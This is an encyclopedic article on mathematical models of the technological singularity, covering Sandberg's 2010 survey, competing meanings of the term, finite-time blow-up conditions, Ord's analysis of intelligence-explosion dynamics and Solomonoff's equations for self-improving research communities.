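# Mathematical models of the technological singularity around 2010

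## The 2010 survey and the meanings of "technological singularity"

The technological singularity is a predicted event or era of radical technological change, after which human life would no longer follow familiar patterns. Most versions of the idea centre on artificial intelligence, though some barely involve it. From the 1960s onwards, physicists, economists and computer scientists wrote equations for such change. They modelled computers that design their own successors and the growth of whole economies, and fitted curves to thousands of years of population estimates. In some of these models, the modelled quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called finite-time blow-up, and much of the debate over the singularity has been about how to interpret it.

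Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) surveyed these models. Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented the paper in Lugano on 8 March 2010, at the closing workshop of AGI-10, the third conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability in all areas). A shorter version, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, followed in July 2011. In 2013, Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the overview in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology about using technology to change the human condition.

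Sandberg wrote the survey because the term had acquired "an unfortunately large number of meanings". Writers switched between them, sometimes within a single essay, and some critics wanted to drop the term. Because the term sounds mathematical, people also wrongly assumed that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, with some quantity going to infinity. Since nothing physical does that, they felt free to ignore the subject.

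### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" came into use for technological change through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the phrase may be his own. Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, instead of just growing to infinity. The phrase was probably a figure of speech, but if either man meant it strictly, he meant something closer to unpredictability than to infinite growth.

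The statistician I. J. Good supplied an argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine could design better machines than people can, and there would follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided, Good added, that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. (Sandberg's quotation stops just before the proviso.)

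Good's premises do not specify how much better each machine is than its designer, or how long each one takes to build. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) describes a case that poses a problem for Good's argument. If each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, machines keep getting better forever, but their intelligence never exceeds double its starting level.

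Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that a runaway would follow. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would begin a third regime and create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge defined the Singularity, however, by its effect on forecasting, as the point at which "our models must be discarded" because the world they described has gone. Good had hinted at the same idea when he wrote that ultraintelligent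 machines will design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Nine meanings

Sandberg identified nine meanings of the term in the literature, lettered them A to I, and attached names to most of them. The table gives one name for each.

| | Meaning | What happens | A proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, inventor |
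| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | The Singularity Institute, a research group |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
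| F | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist |
| G | Complexity disaster | Interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, physicist |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and acceleration turns into deceleration | Theodore Modis, physicist and forecaster |
| I | Infinite progress | Progress in at least one field becomes infinitely fast by a fixed date | Few, if any |

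The meaning in the last row is the only one that requires an infinity, and Sandberg thought that few people, if any, consider it plausible. The only possible exception he found was the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches a state of infinite information at its final moment. The collapse takes a finite amount of physical time, but the minds living through it would experience infinite time and never reach the end. The objection that infinities are unphysical is therefore sound, but it applies to almost nobody's view.

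It doesn't even apply to most of the people whose equations go to infinity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, fitted curves that go to infinity around the middle of this century, and interpreted the infinity as "a transition to a qualitatively new behaviour". This is a reasonable way to treat a model that breaks down, but if the equation must fail before the date it predicts, it is hard to see what the date is worth. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) says that its own models leave out the external limits that would slow the growth, so the date they yield has practically nothing to do with when the slowing starts.

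Some of the nine meanings are compatible. An intelligence explosion (C) would be a case of self-improving technology (B), would produce superintelligence (D), and might well make the future unpredictable (E). Other meanings contradict each other. People who hold A expect the acceleration to continue, while those who hold H expect it to stop, so two people can agree that "the singularity is near" while predicting opposite things about the decades after it.

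The confusion Sandberg complained of is easy to find in print. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that later authors had called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil and Vinge. But Sandberg lists Kurzweil under accelerating change and Vinge under the prediction horizon. He also pointed to differences that cut across all nine meanings. The change might happen to one machine or small group, or to the whole economy. It might take place at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. People also disagree over whether the interesting part is a moment or the long process leading up to it.

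Others have since tried to condense the list. Amnon Eden, who organised conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010, found the debate stuck because it "remained unclear what the arguments under attack actually are". He then edited a volume of essays, *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose overview (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) described the singularity as "an event or phase" that radically changes human civilisation. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) argued that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden traced the metaphor to black holes, where an observer cannot see past the event horizon and quantities such as density become infinite, "or rather meaningless", at the centre.

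This is simpler than the list of nine lettered meanings, but only because it excludes some of them. Neither an inflexion point in the growth of technology nor a crisis of interconnection requires superintelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, defines a singularity hypothesis more generally, as a claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and that the acceleration will end in a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad then argues against the version in which that quantity is the intelligence of self-improving machines. None of these definitions involves infinity.

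### Three speeds of growth

Sandberg focused mainly on the meanings that involve growth, which are A, B, C, G and, to some extent, H. The type of growth matters a good deal here. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially. Hyperbolic growth follows a power of 1/(T − t), where t is time and T is a fixed date, and goes to infinity as t approaches T.

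In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The double exponential's growth rate itself rises by 10 per cent a year, also compounded continuously. For the hyperbolic curve, T is year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
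| 9.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | no value |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |
| 30 | 20 | 194 million | no value |

After five years, the exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic curves are close enough that patchy data would not distinguish them. After thirty years, the double exponential is about ten million times larger than the exponential. It still has a definite value then, and also in year 300, whereas the hyperbolic curve has no value from year 10 onwards.

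*Financial bubbles* (2014) gives a worked example of a quantity that becomes infinite in a finite time. A population growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in 34.65 years. If the growth rate doubles each time the population does, the next doubling takes 17.3 years at 4 per cent, the one after takes 8.7 years at 8 per cent, and so on. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take 69.3 years in total. The doubling times of a double exponential also shrink, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

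Writers on the singularity disagree about which of these meanings they are predicting. According to Walsh, many proponents argue only for exponential growth, and he points out that a curve such as 2^t has no singularity. Thorstad finds that most writers on the intelligence explosion have something faster in mind, which makes sense because exponential growth can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. With a doubling every two years it takes twenty years, which is fast by historical standards but not very explosive.

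Walsh also objects that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential becomes a straight line. This is a serious problem for claims that machine intelligence is growing exponentially, since there is no agreed unit for it. The problem is less serious for claims of hyperbolic growth, because the logarithm of a hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity on the same date.

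### Models in which nothing blows up

Three of the models that Sandberg collected produce something people would call a singularity while every quantity in them stays finite.

The simplest model is linear takeover, which covers meanings D and F. Human ability is a constant, X. Machine ability starts far below X and grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt, where a is the starting level and b is the yearly gain. Machine ability passes human ability at t = (X − a)/b, without any acceleration, and stays ahead from then on.

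The crossing feels sudden because of how observers perceive ability. Sandberg was formalising a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who had argued that people distinguish finely between minds around the human level and hardly at all between minds below it. If so, apparent ability might grow like e^(a+bt) while real ability grows linearly. (Sandberg calls this curve concave, but it is convex, as the argument requires.) If human ability is 10 and machines start at 1 and gain 0.1 a year, they reach 6 after fifty years but look less than 2 per cent as able as a person. They look 37 per cent as able at year 80, draw level at year 90, and look nearly three times as able by year 100. In a footnote, Sandberg gives Vinge's answer, "Yes, but only briefly", to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

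Linear takeover avoids a standard objection, made by Walsh, that singularity arguments treat human intelligence as a tipping point when there is no reason to think it special. In this model, human intelligence is just the level people happen to have. The model's weakness is that it needs a single scale on which both machines and humans can be placed and on which machines gain a steady amount each year. The date when machines overtake humans then depends entirely on numbers the modeller has to supply.

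Logistic growth belongs to meaning H. The case for it starts from resources: exponential growth needs more and more of them, and they run out. Going into space doesn't help in the long run. The volume that anyone can reach in time t is at most a sphere whose radius is t times the speed of light, so it grows only as the cube of t, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. Knowledge is a harder case, and Sandberg was careful about it. Physics does cap the information that fits in a region of space, but at something like 10^43 bits for an object of one kilogram and one metre, which isn't a limit anyone is about to hit. There might, however, be only so many useful facts about nature to find, and the remaining ones might get harder to find as the stock runs down. That gives the equation

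X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t)

where X is knowledge, X′ its rate of growth, K everything there is to know, and r a constant that sets the pace. While X is small the bracket is nearly K and growth is nearly exponential. The yearly gain is largest when X reaches half of K. After that it shrinks, and X creeps up on K without getting there.

On this reading, the singularity is the halfway point of a short transition from very little knowledge to nearly complete knowledge. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of K takes a little over six of the early doubling times. The yearly gains rise until the halfway point, but the percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, so growth is never faster than exponential.

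It is hard to tell in advance that a quantity is following a logistic curve. When X is at 5 per cent of K, the percentage growth rate is only a twentieth below its starting value, and few historical series are good enough to show so small a drop. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* contains a similar warning that inferring a slowdown from the data "may be very tricky". Thorstad argues for scepticism on the same grounds, since many quantities grow fast for a while and then settle into logistic growth, which makes even a long record of acceleration weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

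The third model is about prices. Kay Hamacher, in a chapter on time-horizons in *The future of life and the future of our civilization* (2006), objected that the existing equations for self-improving computers were too coarse because they treated the economy as a single unit and left out competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. By Sandberg's account, Hamacher replaced them with a cobweb model. Producers bring a quantity of a good to market, buyers' demand for that quantity sets the price, and producers use that price to decide how much to make in the next cycle.

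Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, the price may settle down, follow a regular cycle, or behave chaotically. In the chaotic case, a small error in measuring today's market grows exponentially. If the error doubles every round, an initial error of 0.1% makes the forecast useless after ten rounds, and measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten more. The market then has a prediction horizon (meaning E), even though no price ever goes to infinity. Hamacher found that such a horizon became more likely as he varied the model to imitate new products displacing old ones.

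Textbook supply and demand curves cannot produce chaos, though. If demand always falls as the quantity rises and supply always rises with the price, each round reverses the direction of the last, and such a one-dimensional system can only settle, alternate or spiral outwards. For chaos, at least one curve has to bend back on itself. Hamacher's horizon is also probably not the one Vinge had in mind. In a chaotic market, the horizon stays about the same number of rounds ahead of the forecaster, much as it does with the weather, whereas Vinge's is attached to an event and gets closer over time.

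### Why write equations at all

Following the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, Sandberg advised against taking any of these models too literally, and said that their predictions may matter less than how changing an assumption affects the outcome. He wrote that models are useful "because they force us to show our assumptions".

According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nobody had yet investigated the assumptions behind the singularity story in detail, despite some efforts. Good's paragraph shows how much a verbal argument can leave unspecified. It is compatible both with machines that level off at twice their starting ability and with an intelligence explosion that takes an afternoon. Writing an equation requires more specific assumptions. Anyone who writes that ability X grows at the rate kX^p has to choose a value for p, the feedback exponent, which fixes how strongly present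 ability speeds up further growth. Whether X ever reaches infinity depends on that choice.

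## When growth reaches infinity in finite time

In the equation dX/dt = kX^p, X can stand for computing power, knowledge or the size of an economy, and k is a positive constant that scales the growth rate. The exponent p determines how much the yearly gain changes when X doubles. If p = 1, the gain also doubles, and X grows exponentially from its starting level X₀, following X₀e^(kt). If p is below 1, the gain less than doubles, and the percentage growth rate falls as X rises. If p is above 1, the gain more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns, and the percentage growth rate rises with X.

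For every p except 1, the solution is

X(t) = [X₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and X eventually grows as a power of time. With p = 0 it rises in a straight line, with p = ½ roughly as the square of the time, and with p = 0.9 as the tenth power. Exponential growth eventually overtakes all of these. If p is above 1, 1 − p is negative, so the bracket shrinks at a steady rate until it reaches zero. The power outside the bracket is also negative, so X goes to infinity at that moment.

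Setting the bracket to zero gives the date. It looks simplest in terms of g, the growth rate at the start (the yearly gain divided by the level, or kX₀^(p−1)):

t* = 1/((p − 1)g)

A modeller therefore needs only two numbers to date the infinity: today's growth rate and the exponent.

The case p = 2 is easy to work out by hand. If X grows at the rate kX², its reciprocal 1/X falls at the constant rate k. If X starts at 1 and k = 0.1, growth begins at 10 per cent a year and 1/X equals 1 − 0.1t. This reciprocal falls to 0.5 in year 5, 0.1 in year 9, 0.01 in year 9.9 and zero in year 10. At those times X is 2, 10, 100 and infinite, as shown in the hyperbolic column of the earlier table of growth speeds.

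Kendiukhov (2020) applied this case to AI in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. While humans design AI, its level grows exponentially. Once AI is as able as its engineers, it takes over their job and the equation switches to p = 2. Kendiukhov used processor performance as a crude stand-in for AI's level and assumed that it doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of about 46 per cent a year. AI's level then reaches infinity 1/0.46, or about 2.2, years after AI takes over. Kendiukhov offered the numbers only as an illustration, and the 2.2 years follow entirely from the choice of p = 2.

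Output can reach infinity in finite time even if the exponent is barely above 1. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, the economist Robert Solow (1994) considered a country that invests a tenth of its output, has a capital stock worth about a year's output, and has output proportional to capital raised to the power 1.05. Capital starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, and the formula gives infinite output in 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200 years. Many quantities eventually pass any bound, but Solow wrote that this one will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". He doubted that anyone could detect returns as weak as those in his example in the data. Putting the date a million years off would require an exponent as close to 1 as 1.00001.

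### Other rates of growth

A power of X is only one possible rule. Suppose X grows at the rate f(X), where f is any positive function. Climbing a small step dX at that speed takes a time dX/f(X), so the whole climb from X₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dX/f(X), from X₀ to infinity

The blow-up condition is that the integral is finite, in which case X blows up at t*. If the integral is infinite, X has a finite value at every date, however fast it grows. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states the condition exactly. If f is positive from X₀ upwards and does not change too abruptly (is "locally Lipschitz"), the integral equals the time for which the solution exists. f must be positive because X can never get past a level at which f is zero.

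When f(X) = X², the integral is finite because each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the earlier population example. When f(X) = X, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so X does not reach infinity in finite time.

Mathematicians call this test Osgood's criterion, although William Osgood was working on a different problem in 1898. According to *Sharp uniqueness conditions for one-dimensional, autonomous ordinary differential equations* (2018), he was looking for conditions under which an equation has only one solution. A quantity that starts at zero, where its growth rate f is also zero, stays there if the integral of 1/f is infinite near zero, because leaving would take forever. The blow-up condition applies the same reasoning to how long a quantity takes to reach infinity.

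Random shocks don't necessarily change whether X reaches infinity in finite time. Foondun and Nualart (2019), in *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations*, give a short argument for an equation with added noise. Over any finite period the noise adds at most a finite amount to X, which is no more help than a higher starting value, and that can't make X reach infinity if the equation without noise doesn't allow it. If the blow-up condition holds, noise that wanders far enough will eventually raise X so high, for long enough, that X reaches infinity within that time. The argument assumes that the size of the shocks doesn't depend on X, whereas a recession reduces output by more in a large economy than in a small one.

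When f(X) is a power of X, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but this isn't true of every function. Suppose f(X) = kX·log X, using natural logarithms, and let L = log X. The relative growth rate of X is then kL, and L rises at that same rate, so dL/dt = kL. L therefore grows exponentially, and X, which is e^L, grows double exponentially but never reaches infinity. If instead f(X) = kX·(log X)², then dL/dt = kL², which is the p = 2 case, so L and X both reach infinity in finite time.

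Start both at X = 2.72, where the logarithm is 1, with growth of 10 per cent a year. After nine years X has reached 12 under the plain logarithm and 22,000 under the squared one. At 9.9 years the figures are 15 and about 10^43, and in year 10 the squared version runs out of values. (Starting from X = 1 would get nowhere, because log 1 is zero. The roboticist Hans Moravec got round this by adding 1 to each logarithmic term. Sandberg gives the solutions as exp(e^t − 1), which is always finite, and exp(tan t), which is infinite when t reaches π/2.)

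The table shows how X grows for a range of rules, leaving out constants.

| f(X) | X grows roughly like | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/X | √t | No |
| constant | t | No |
| √X | t² | No |
| X | e^t | No |
| X·log X | e^(e^t) | No |
| X·log X·log(log X) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| X·(log X)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| X^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| X² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^X | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

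In the bottom row, f(X) = e^X gives very strong feedback, yet the blow-up can be almost invisible until it happens. If X starts at zero and reaches infinity after one year, it is only 4.6 when 99 per cent of the year has passed and 13.8 about half a minute before the end.

Most of this table comes from Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined recent models in which AI systems help to build their successors. Many of them use a power of X, and Ord objects that this doesn't distinguish growth that blows up from growth that is only faster than exponential. He thinks X·log X could plausibly arise if X counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same form for similar reasons. Still, the range between exponential growth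 and blow-up is narrow, and a little duplicated effort would push growth out of it. Ord would have treated this range as a footnote if feedback in AI research had been continuous.

### Feedback that comes in steps

An AI system that improves AI does so in steps. It helps to design and train another system, which then takes over, and each step takes time. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them. A smooth curve describes steps that short well enough, but it describes steps of months or years less well.

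In the stepwise version, each turn of the loop adds f(X) to X:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + f(Xₙ)

If every step takes the same time, X cannot reach infinity in finite time, whatever f is. Only finitely many steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

With f(X) = X², a starting value of 1 and one step a year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. The stepwise version reaches 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the following years. It passes 10 trillion in year 6 and has 209 digits in year 10. Such double exponential growth is quite ordinary in stepwise models. In continuous equations, superexponential growth without infinities required a carefully chosen logarithm, but with steps of fixed length, every rule that produces superexponential growth gives a finite value at every step.

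Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, had made a related point about a model of world output. The model reaches infinity only because it treats investment and invention as an endless series of infinitesimal impulses, each of which takes effect at once. Computer simulations of such a model use small finite steps and never reach infinity; they stop when the numbers get too big for the machine. Roodman thought the smooth approximation might work well at a growth rate of 1 per cent a year but perhaps not at 1 per cent an hour. This concedes little, since output in the stepwise model still becomes "stupendously big".

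The steps need not stay the same length. A faster AI system might build its successor sooner, so Ord lets each turn of the loop have its own duration, which he calls the generation time. X then blows up exactly when two things are true:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period
- the gains add up to infinity, so that X doesn't level off on the way

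Suppose the first generation takes half a year, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and each adds 1 to X. All the generations together take one year, and by the end of it X has passed every finite level, even though the gain per generation stayed constant. In Solomonoff's model of AI progress, an early example of the same mechanism, each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next.

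Shrinking generation times make X infinite in finite time only if they shrink fast enough. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. After ten years there have been 12,366 generations, and the latest took about 42 minutes. After twenty years a generation takes about a tenth of a second. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … is infinite, so only finitely many generations occur before any given date, and X stays finite.

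Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two systems. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies X by 2^X. In the second, it takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to X. Only the second system reaches infinity in finite time, even though its gains are far smaller.

The distinction can matter little in practice, since the system that never reaches infinity would be the more worrying of this pair. If both start at 1, that system reaches a number 620 digits long in a little over two years. The other reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but one year before that, after roughly 10^200 generations, its X has grown by about 461.

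Ord is right, however, that generation time can show whether growth will reach infinity in finite time when the more familiar doubling time cannot. In the example with yearly steps and f(X) = X², the sixth step multiplies X by more than three million, an average of one doubling every 17 days. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero in later years, so a forecaster who tracked it alone would expect X to reach infinity, even though the fixed yearly step rules that out.

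A continuous equation can also contain a delay. If growth today depends on the level of X one year ago, X cannot blow up. Growth during the coming year depends only on values that already exist, so X is still finite when the year ends, and the same holds for every later year. This argument requires a minimum delay. Ichida studies feedback from all past levels at once, with older levels given less weight, so some of the feedback is a century old and some is almost instantaneous. If growth depends on this weighted total raised to any power above 1, X does blow up, even if the average delay is long.

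So it isn't enough to show that AI research is slow on average. Ord himself lists feedback loops that take decades (developing a new generation of chip-making machinery), months (finding a better way to train models), and seconds (rewriting the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools). He expects the loops that take seconds to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. That seems likely, but it is a claim about AI engineering that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

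### What X measures

Chess illustrates Walsh's objection that a change of scale can turn exponential growth into a straight line. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their playing strength, defined by their odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore roughly exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord sees no obvious reason to prefer either description.

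Blow-up is much less sensitive to such choices. When X follows dX/dt = kX², its logarithm L follows dL/dt = ke^L, so switching to the logarithmic scale moves us from the X² row of the table to the e^X row without changing the blow-up date. Squaring X instead lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5 and doubles the growth rate, so the formula t* = 1/((p − 1)g) still gives the same date. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures blows up, so does the other, though growth before the blow-up may be faster than exponential in only one of them.

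Other measures can go to infinity with no great consequence. If a machine breaks down once an hour, and engineers reduce the number of breakdowns per hour by 0.1 every year, the average time between failures is 1, 2, 10 and 100 hours in years 0, 5, 9 and 9.9, and infinite in year 10. These are exactly the numbers of the hyperbolic curve, but the infinity means only that the machine has stopped breaking down, which may be hard to achieve but is not paradoxical. Ord calls such a case a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

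This matters for the "time horizon", one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to estimate the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Ord points out that the time horizon behaves rather like a time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, however long they were, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at thinking of anything new. A long time horizon also would not automatically speed up the feedback loop, because it measures how long a system can keep working, not how quickly it works.

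Computing efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure of intelligence, although it is directly relevant to speed. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited computing power might not help much with other problems, so efficiency could, in principle, go to infinity while some abilities stayed below human level.

### What measurements can settle

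The blow-up condition depends on every value of X up to infinity, but measurements cover only some of them. A process can grow slowly over the whole observed range and blow up later, or grow quickly over that range and then slow down. Ord infers that no finite set of measurements can confirm or exclude a blow-up without a strong assumption about the form of f. Knowing that f curves upwards everywhere isn't enough, since X·log X does so and never blows up.

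A quantity X that grows at a rate of X^1.1 reaches infinity in finite time, while one that grows at a rate of X·log X does not. But X·log X is larger than X^1.1 from X = 4 to about 3 quadrillion, so data covering fifteen orders of magnitude would show faster growth under the rule without a singularity.

The date formula can mislead in the same way. Suppose X really grows by kX·log X per year, with k = 0.1, but an analyst assumes a power law. Measuring how strongly growth responds to small changes in X gives the analyst an exponent of 1 + 1/log X, which is 1.14 when X is a thousand, 1.07 when it is a million, and always above 1. The current growth rate, as a fraction of X, is 0.1·log X. When the analyst puts these two numbers into the formula, the logarithms cancel, so the predicted infinity is always ten years away, whenever the measurement is made.

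Ord warns that if an AI measure grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many readers of the recent literature would mistake this for hyperbolic growth. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is much slower than even a double exponential. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for a coming explosion. He would also check whether the exponent is rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink, and he suggests that governments might require AI companies to report them.

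### Using a model that contains an infinity

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to prevent a real infinity. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. All the generations together take ten years, so if each one raises X by half, X is infinite in year 10. If no generation can take less than a month, growth is the same for the first 9.2 years, during which X increases about 17,000-fold. After that the generations come monthly. In year 10, X is about 650,000 times its starting level and growing exponentially, by a factor of 130 a year.

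The model that reached infinity was exactly right for 92 per cent of the time and wrong only about the end. Ord expects roughly this sequence for AI: exponential growth at the speed of human research, superexponential growth as automation shortens the loop, much faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau. The limits of intelligence itself might cause the plateau, but the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data could cause it far earlier.

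The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen rejected such models in 2007, Sandberg recounts. They argued that knowledge cannot become infinite in a finite time, so p cannot exceed 1 in an equation for the growth of knowledge. They also excluded any p below 1, because knowledge would then have started from nothing at a definite date in the past, and this left only exponential growth. Sandberg replied that nobody should expect so abstract a model to hold for all time. Exponential growth also gives implausible results when extended far enough. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years increases by a factor of about 10^86, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

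Sandberg compares these infinities to the ones in theories of gravity. In Newton's theory, the force between two point masses goes to infinity as the distance between them shrinks to zero. Einstein's theory has infinities too, at the centres of black holes. Physicists conclude that the theories stop applying at those points, but still use them to calculate orbits. On this view, a growth model's plausibility depends on how well it fits the past and present, not on how it behaves at the infinity.

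The comparison with Newton's theory of gravity is a good defence of the equations, but a weaker defence of any particular forecast. People trust Newton's theory because it has made precise predictions for centuries at distances where it works. Growth models are fitted to a few noisy data series, and several rules that predict very different futures can fit those series about equally well.

The date t* is useful because it limits how long the equation can hold. By then, some factor left out of the model must have changed the path of growth, and the change need not be a gentle levelling-off. Roodman simulated an economy that used up natural resources. Output accelerated much as it had in the version without depletion, then fell to zero when the resources ran out.

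## Equations for machines that improve machines

The earliest equations for self-improving computers in Sandberg's survey are by Ray Solomonoff, who worked mainly on a mathematical theory of inductive reasoning. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed milestones toward machines more capable than the whole community of computer scientists, and used two equations to estimate how long the last stage would take.

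### Solomonoff's research community

Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together, on a scale where the human researchers alone make C = 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dC/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = AC

The first equation gives the number of researchers that a year's budget adds, which rises as computing gets cheaper. The second makes the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles x every four years, so A is (log 2)/4, or 0.1733. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community.

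The second equation is the same as dx/dt = ACx. Dividing it by the first gets rid of time and leaves dx/dC = AC/R, so x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation gives

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the squared term dominates and the feedback exponent is 2, so C reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. When R equals A/2, the constants cancel, leaving dC/dt = AC²/2, and C reaches infinity after 2/A, or about 11.5 years.

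Solomonoff printed the waiting time for three levels of spending, and Sandberg repeated the figures. All three are slightly too long. Integrating the equation gives

t* = 2 arctan(√b)/(A√b), where b = 2R/A − 1

(When R is below A/2, b is negative, and the inverse hyperbolic tangent of √|b| takes the place of the arctangent.)

| R | Printed in 1985 and 2010 | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
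| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The error was already in the 1985 paper. The paper doesn't explain where its figures came from, but a computer may have stepped the equation forward a hundredth of a year at a time. That method would overshoot by about this much, because each step would use the growth rate from the start of the step. An error of a tenth of a year doesn't affect the more important result that cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

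The paper also used the equation to estimate dates. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to 100 million dollars. Spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1. This puts the start in 2025 and the infinity around 2036, provided somebody has worked out how to program the machines by then. Solomonoff thought the general theory of problem solving that this required could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 years much more likely.

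Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a community that grows at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. This is much less cautious than it sounds. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size. It reaches a hundred times that size only about six weeks before the infinity, when computing power per dollar is doubling every two weeks. Ord points out that practical limits restrict how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially when it needs a new method. A factor of ten is much easier to believe, because computing power per dollar still takes almost five months to double at that point.

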